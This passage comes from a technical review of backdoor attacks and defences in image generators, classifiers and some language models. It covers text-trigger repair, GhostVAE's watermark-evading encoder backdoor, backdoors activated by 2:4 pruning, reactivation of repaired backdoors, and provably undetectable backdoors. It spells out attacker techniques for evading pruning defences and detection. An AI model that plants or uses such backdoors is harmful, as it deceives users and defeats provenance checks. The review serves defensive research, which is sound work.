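Text triggers need a different approach because a prompt is a sequence of words, with no continuous pattern to adjust. In *Backdoor Sentinel*, Wang and colleagues avoid inversion by starting from one triggered prompt that a detector has caught. A language model expands it into 100 longer prompts that keep the original wording, so each still contains the unidentified trigger. A reference model generates the correct image for each prompt, while the backdoored model generates the image the attacker intended.

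The repair then retrains the backdoored model on these pairs, at the denoising steps where its noise predictions had changed abruptly. One loss term trains it to denoise the correct pictures when it receives the triggered prompt. Another pushes apart its predictions for the correct and poisoned pictures. The retraining takes 50 steps, or about three minutes on one graphics processor.

On backdoored copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4, Wang and colleagues compared the method with UCE and REFACT, two older techniques that erase a concept by editing weights. Each cell shows the attack success rate (ASR), followed by the FID on clean prompts.

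| Backdoor | No defence | REFACT | UCE | Backdoor Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, single-token trigger | 100% / 39.3 | 0.5% / 39.4 | 0.8% / 128.5 | 0% / 43.5 |
| BadT2I, sentence trigger | 100% / 41.2 | 74.5% / 41.2 | 0.1% / 46.7 | 0% / 46.6 |
| EvilEdit, object replacement | 46.8% / 36.3 | 37.3% / 36.8 | 0.6% / 112.4 | 4% / 44.4 |
| Personalised object | 92.9% / 54.8 | 81.7% / 54.8 | 91.4% / 73.3 | 2% / 35.1 |

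The new method cut the average ASR from 84.9% to 1.5%, while UCE cut it to 23.2% and REFACT to 48.5%. UCE often removed the backdoor by ruining the model, while REFACT preserved clean quality but worked well only against the single-token trigger. The new method's average FID was 42.4, slightly better than the 42.9 of the untreated models, because a fall of almost 20 points for one backdoor outweighed rises of 4 to 8 points for the other three.

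A triggered prompt alone was not enough. With only the first loss term, the average ASR stayed at 39.2%. With both terms but the 50 training steps spread over the whole denoising process, it was 29.7%. For the sentence trigger, 200 such steps reduced the ASR to 0.3%, but clean FID rose to 50.6, compared with 46.6 for the targeted repair.

The repair is meant for companies that have fine-tuned a backdoored model on their own data and want to keep the result. It also needs a reference model that draws the triggered prompt properly. This can be a different model, and Wang and colleagues also used Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the reference for repairing the larger SDXL. They did not test *Diff-Cleanse* or Elijah, which were built for triggers in the starting noise, so their comparison doesn't show whether pruning could remove these text backdoors with similar drawbacks.

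## Backdoors that survive pruning

Pruning works best when some neurons serve the backdoor and do little else. An attacker can defeat it by planting the backdoor in neurons that the model also needs for its normal work, as in case B of the five-channel example. Light pruning then leaves the backdoor in place and heavy pruning ruins the model, which is roughly what happened with SemBD on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

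### Shared neurons

The most direct evidence comes from *Temporal Poisoning*, which studies spiking-network classifiers that label recordings from a camera that logs each change in brightness as a separate event. The attacker squeezes the events in some training recordings into a short burst and leaves the labels correct. For handwritten digits, altering 59 of the 60,000 recordings gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%.

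Dormancy pruning did little against this attack, which the researchers attribute to the trigger using the same neurons as clean recordings. In one of the digit classifiers, pruning did not lower the attack success rate at all, even though the pruned layer probably had spare capacity, with 2,048 neurons to distinguish ten digits.

They did not measure which neurons responded to the trigger, but another of their tests fits this explanation. On the same digit classifier, a method that looks for unusual firing rates in this layer flagged all the altered recordings and only 1% of the clean ones, so the trigger did change the layer's activity. Ranking neurons by that change might have found some that ranking by dormancy missed, but it would require recordings that contain the trigger.

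Pruning can sometimes remove a backdoor planted with correctly labelled images. In *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, Yang, Xu and colleagues applied fine-pruning to CIFAR-10 classifiers with several kinds of backdoor. Against an attack with correct labels, it cut the ASR from 93.8% to 8.2%, but clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 87.8%, as one would expect if pruning reached the backdoor only by removing neurons that the classifier needed. Against DFST, an attack that hides its trigger in the network's internal features, fine-pruning lowered accuracy by 16 points and left the ASR at 100%. Their own defence reduced the ASR of DFST to 0.7% and lowered accuracy by two points, so other methods can still remove a backdoor that survives fine-pruning.

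### GhostVAE

*Robust Watermarks Meet Backdoored Models* reports the fullest test of both defences on part of an image generator. Its attack, GhostVAE, plants a backdoor in the image encoders of Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and Flux 1.0 to stop software from recognising a picture as AI-generated.

These watermarks are patterns that the generator hides in its starting noise. To check a picture, a detector encodes it, runs the denoising process backwards to estimate the starting noise, and looks for the pattern. Of the three schemes the researchers tested, Tree-Ring draws rings in the noise's frequency spectrum, while Gaussian Shading and PRCMark store a coded message in the signs of the noise values.

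In this scenario, a dishonest supplier installs an approved watermark but supplies a tampered encoder. Favoured users then add the trigger to their pictures before publishing them. Generating a picture from a prompt uses only the decoder, so the tampering does not affect the generated pictures. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of watermarked pictures that the detector misses once they carry the trigger. Clean quality is the detection rate on watermarked pictures without the trigger.

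If E₀ is the original encoder, E the tampered one and δ the trigger, the backdoor target is

E(x + δ) ≈ −E₀(x)

The trigger reverses the sign of every number in the latent. This scrambles messages stored in the signs and moves Tree-Ring's pattern away from the one the detector tests for. The latent's overall statistics stay much the same, so checking its distribution would reveal little.

The attackers designed the trigger to survive input compression. It is a single pattern for all pictures and changes no pixel value by more than 8 out of 255. While computing the pattern, the software blurs it and penalises differences in power between the triggered and original pictures in each frequency band. Photographs have most of their power at low frequencies, so this pushes the trigger towards the coarse patterns that JPEG preserves.

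The attack is also built to withstand inspection of the weights. During training, one loss term keeps the encoder's output on clean pictures unchanged, and another keeps the weights of each layer's channels statistically close to those of the original encoder. This should help the backdoor survive defences such as CLP, which removes channels with unusual weights.

| Model | Watermark | Detection rate, original encoder | Detection rate, backdoored encoder | ASR with trigger |
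|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Tree-Ring | 96.8% | 93.5% | 88.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Gaussian Shading | 95.9% | 98.7% | 86.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | PRCMark | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SDXL | Tree-Ring | 98.1% | 90.1% | 97.1% |
| SDXL | Gaussian Shading | 98.6% | 87.0% | 93.8% |
| SDXL | PRCMark | 94.0% | 86.4% | 99.0% |
| Flux 1.0 | Tree-Ring | 94.5% | 94.0% | 99.1% |
| Flux 1.0 | Gaussian Shading | 99.8% | 100% | 92.5% |
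| Flux 1.0 | PRCMark | 99.7% | 99.6% | 96.0% |

On SDXL the detection rate fell by 8 to 12 points, which an auditor with the original encoder might notice. The trigger can also be much fainter. With changes of at most 2 out of 255, the ASR ranged from 80.9% to 100% across the nine combinations, and the triggered pictures had a PSNR of about 44 dB against the originals.

The attack depends on training the encoder. Without this training, the trigger acts as an ordinary adversarial perturbation, and at full strength it hid only 31.6% of PRCMark watermarks on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

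#### Compression and other input tests

The researchers applied a range of treatments to 100 pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 with PRCMark watermarks. They repeated each test with a trigger computed without the blur or the frequency penalty. The second column below is the share of watermarks that the detector missed when no trigger was present. An ASR means little unless it is well above that share.

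| Treatment | Missed without any trigger | ASR, trigger without the robustness step | ASR, full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 80 | 2% | 99% | 100% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 7% | 41% | 100% |
| JPEG, quality 40 | 14% | 32% | 100% |
| Resizing by a factor of 0.85 | 0% | 97% | 99% |
| Gaussian noise, strongest setting | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| DiffPure, 5 steps | 13% | 29% | 100% |
| DiffPure, 15 steps | 47% | 54% | 99% |
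| Cropping to 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Rotation by 0.5° | 1% | 95% | 100% |
| Rotation by 1° | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Posting to X and downloading | 0% | 100% | 100% |

JPEG compression was a fairly good defence against the simpler trigger. At quality 60 it cut the ASR from 99% or more to 41% and lowered detection by seven points. DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and removes it with a diffusion model, nearly erased the simpler trigger at 15 steps, leaving the ASR only seven points above the rate of missed watermarks without a trigger. Neither treatment had any real effect on the full attack.

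Cropping an image, or rotating it by a degree or more, is enough to stop the detector from finding the watermark, so these tests cannot show whether the trigger still works. Processing by the site X left both the watermark and the trigger working, so an encoder's user cannot count on ordinary sharing to remove the trigger.

#### Pruning tests

The researchers tried dormancy pruning, CLP and ANP on the Stable Diffusion 2.1 encoder with PRCMark watermarks. They removed dormant channels in 20 steps of 0.15%, or about 3% in total if each step removed new ones. They varied the CLP threshold u from 0.5 to 5 and the ANP mask threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. Under all three methods, the detection rate fell as pruning increased, while the ASR stayed high apart from one brief, small dip. They present these results only as curves.

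The high ASR at heavy pruning is weak evidence that the backdoor survived. A damaged encoder loses watermarks with or without a trigger in the picture, so the ASR rises towards 100% as the model fails. The early part of the curves matters more, because watermark detection was already declining there without any lasting fall in the ASR. A cleaner test would check whether the trigger still reversed the latent's signs, a result that does not depend on the watermark detector.

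The tests also do not show why pruning failed. The researchers attribute the attack's stealth partly to the alignment of the weights, but they did not repeat the pruning tests on an encoder without that alignment. The choice of target may matter as much. To output the negative of the correct latent, the encoder has to compute the correct latent first, so the backdoor probably relies on most of the neurons used for normal encoding.

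The sign reversal would also defeat one way of finding trigger-responsive neurons. If a channel's values at the encoder's output average about zero, reversing their signs keeps the average near zero, so the response score D_k stays small even though the trigger has changed every value. Trigger-activated change would be large, because opposite changes do not cancel in that measure. Consistent with this, when the researchers tried to sort clean and triggered pictures into two groups by their final activations, they were right at most 52.6% of the time on Stable Diffusion 2.1, compared with 50% for guessing. None of their pruning tests used a reconstructed trigger.

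#### Fine-tuning and replacing the encoder

Three kinds of fine-tuning, each run for ten epochs on 8,000 clean images, did no better. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the ASR slightly. FT-SAM, which is meant to disturb the neurons behind a backdoor, had much the same effect on two of the watermarks, but on Tree-Ring the detection rate dropped sharply midway and only partly recovered. I-BAU, which searches for input changes that fool the model and trains it to ignore them, ruined detection on all three watermarks, and the ASR rose to nearly 100% as a result. The learning rate was 0.00001, as low as in the codec tests, so stronger fine-tuning might still work.

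Replacing the encoder was the most effective defence. Checking pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 with a different public version of the same encoder reduced the ASR to between 29.5% and 35.2%, while the detection rate stayed between 94.2% and 100%. The remaining ASR is close to the 31.6% that the trigger achieved on an untampered encoder, so the swap seems to have removed the backdoor's contribution and left the adversarial effect. An attacker who computed the trigger to work across encoders raised the ASR to between 54.6% and 61.9%.

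Replacing a part is possible only if a trustworthy version exists and fits the rest of the model. That is often true of image encoders, which many models share. Latent image editors use the same type of encoder to process the user's photograph, but the researchers tested GhostVAE only on watermark detection.

### Pruning that activates a backdoor

Many people prune models for speed rather than to remove backdoors. A common scheme, 2:4 sparsity, keeps the two largest of every four neighbouring weights and sets the others to zero. Recent Nvidia chips can then run the model up to twice as fast. *Silent Until Sparse* (Guo, Brau and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can publish a classifier that behaves normally until the user prunes it this way.

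An attacker can put a backdoor in the weights that pruning will keep, then adjust the other weights to cancel its effect until the model is pruned. Suppose a trigger raises four inputs to a neuron by 1, 1, 2 and 2, and their weights are 0.9, 0.8, −0.5 and −0.4. The neuron's total input changes by 0.9 + 0.8 − 1.0 − 0.8 = −0.1, so it barely reacts. Pruning deletes the two weights that are smallest in magnitude, and the same trigger then raises the total input by 1.7.

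Across ten classifiers on three image datasets, the average attack success rate (ASR) was about 4% before pruning and 99.9% after 2:4 pruning. Clean accuracy also rose slightly. An earlier attack of this kind had its average ASR fall from 99.4% to 67.9% when the pruning software first reordered the weights, which it often does to keep more of the large ones. The new attack kept the offsetting weights small enough that reordering made no difference.

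CLP did not help, because the unpruned model has no active backdoor for it to find. When the researchers applied CLP before 2:4 pruning, the ASR was between 96.9% and 100%. Fine-tuning the pruned classifiers on clean images left the ASR at 99.7% or more. The researchers recommend checking for backdoors after compressing a model and after any fine-tuning, not only on the downloaded version.

Yang and colleagues designed their defence, Logit-Margin Repulsion (LMR), to cover both ordinary backdoors and those that compression activates. It first trains a copy of the classifier to get clean pictures wrong. Normal behaviour collapses, the backdoor mostly does not, and the class that the copy now favours is the likely target. The next step pushes that class away on clean pictures from every other class. If z_c is the classifier's score for the suspect class and z_j its score for another class j,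 the added loss is

max(0, z_c − max_j z_j + m)

with m set to 3. The loss reaches zero only when the best other class leads by at least 3. A trigger, or a shift caused by compression, then has to close a wider gap to change the answer. Finally, the software removes the connections to the suspect class that changed most during this step, keeps them at zero, and fine-tunes the rest.

Yang and colleagues tested this on the earlier pruning-activated attack, using a CIFAR-10 classifier. The attack's ASR was 0.4% before compression and 99.99% after the software pruned half the weights. The table shows the results of applying a defence before that pruning.

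| Defence applied before pruning | ASR after pruning | Clean accuracy after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 81.7% |
| Fine-pruning | 83.0% | 83.6% |
| MNP, which prunes neurons by magnitude | 4.7% | 81.5% |
| LMR | 1.5% | 84.1% |

Fine-pruning fails on this attack for the same reason as CLP, but MNP does nearly as well as the newer LMR. Nobody has reported a test of LMR against *Silent Until Sparse*. LMR did cut the ASR from 99.7% to 0.5% on a related attack, in which the backdoor appears when the user rounds the weights to 8 bits to save memory.

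All of these models are classifiers, and LMR needs a class to push away. But the cancellation trick does not depend on classes, and people often round or prune image generators to fit them on smaller graphics cards. In principle, an attacker could plant such a backdoor in a generator, and a user who checked only the downloaded file would miss it.

### Reviving a backdoor after a repair

A repair can also appear to work because the tester tried only the original trigger. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) measured how much of a backdoor remained in image classifiers and CLIP models after existing defences had lowered the attack success rate (ASR). By their measure, most of the backdoor was often still there.

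They then searched for a small change to the original trigger, the same for every picture, that would make the repaired model produce the target again. This worked when the attacker had a copy of the repaired model, when the attacker could only send it queries, and when the attacker had to compute the change on a similar model and hope that it carried over. The backdoors were still in the repaired models but no longer responded to the original trigger.

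Two studies of diffusion models also found triggers other than the planted one. When An and colleagues left one term out of Elijah's repair, a second search found a new trigger, and Truong and Le often found triggers that worked better than the planted one. However, a search for a pattern that fools the model can succeed even if the model never had a backdoor. GhostVAE's trigger, for example, worked on nearly a third of pictures with an untampered encoder. A fair test would run the same search on a clean model and compare the size of the change needed.

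### Backdoors designed to be undetectable

In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that a backdoor in certain very simple networks with random weights can be impossible to detect, even for someone who can read every weight. The proof assumes that some mathematical problems are hard. In 2026 researchers are trying to extend the idea to the networks people use.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, attack image classifiers that someone else has already trained. They add a faint signal along a secret direction to some of the weights in the final layers, and cover it with random Gaussian noise. The secret direction involves only a few of the many coordinates. Finding it amounts to a problem called sparse PCA, in which one has to decide whether a set of vectors came from

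N(0, I) or N(0, I + θ·vvᵀ)

where v is an unknown direction with few nonzero entries and θ is the strength of the signal. The first distribution is pure noise, and the second is noise that varies slightly more along v. Mathematicians believe that no efficient method can tell them apart when θ is small enough, though nobody has proved it.

The proof compares the backdoored classifier with the original classifier plus Gaussian noise alone, and shows that any efficient method of telling the two apart would also solve sparse PCA. It assumes that the original classifier's margins are large enough for the noise not to change its outputs. In tests on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was between 93.5% and 99.6%, and three existing detectors did little better than guessing. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 points, and a user who knew the original's accuracy could notice the larger losses.

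Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that nobody would normally publish the reference model, since its weights carry added noise. They also point out that the proof assumes ReLU, a simple activation function that many modern networks do not use.

One backdoor attack uses a direction that the classifier has already learned. The attacker finds the direction in the classifier's activations that best separates two classes, such as ships and trucks, and strengthens the weights along it. A trigger then pushes pictures of one class over the boundary into the other. The backdoor is conjectured, but not proven, to be undetectable when a company has trained the model for a customer who has no clean version to compare it with. It is not yet known how weak the signal has to be.

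This takes the shared-neuron design to its limit, and Eggen and colleagues expected it to resist removal. They pruned two kinds of classifier across 16 pairs of classes until clean accuracy had dropped by 5%. The ASR stayed at 89% or higher for 12 pairs and fell to between 44% and 75% for the other four. Some of this resilience is unrelated to the backdoor, because the triggers also fooled the untampered classifiers, in as many as 96% of cases for one pair. The clearest evidence that the backdoor itself survives comes from a pair of blood-cell types on a transformer, where the trigger never worked on the clean classifier and the ASR was 89% before pruning and 75% after.

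The proof by Choudhary and colleagues covers only detection, so an undetectable backdoor may still be removable. In their tests, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate, but too inconsistently to rely on. They call for more work on defences that neutralise a backdoor without first finding it.

For one construction, the mathematics does have a consequence for pruning. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a first layer whose weight matrix A looks almost exactly like random Gaussian numbers, so that even unlimited computing power would not reliably tell it from an honest one. The attacker knows a secret vector z, with every entry +1 or −1, for which

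|a_i · z| ≤ κ√n for every row a_i of A

Here n is the number of inputs, and κ is small. For a truly random row, the product would typically be about √n in size. The product here is much smaller, so changing the input along z barely changes the layer's output. The attacker can use this to alter an input heavily with little effect on the output, and nobody else can feasibly find such a vector. Deleting neurons from the layer deletes rows, but the inequality holds for each row separately, so no amount of this pruning removes the weakness. Retraining the layer could remove it. The construction applies to a layer with random weights and fewer outputs than inputs, which is far from the design of a current image generator.

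*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes a limit on attackers who can only supply poisoned training examples, in which only the labels reveal the rule for what counts as a trigger. If ordinary training can learn that rule from the attacker's examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it the same way. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot plant it. Experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this.

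The argument is about reconstructing the trigger rule, and Kaneko states that removal is a separate question. It also assumes that the defender has examples of triggered inputs, not only clean pictures. It does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly, as in the two classifier attacks above.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows theoretically that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it or seeing the model's weights. One technique cleans the whole model, provided that the correct answers nearly follow a function dominated by a few simple wave patterns. Another corrects the answer for one input at a time, with high probability and more efficiently. Both were developed for models that assign labels, and the wave-pattern assumption has no obvious equivalent for an image generator, which can produce many acceptable images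 for the same prompt.
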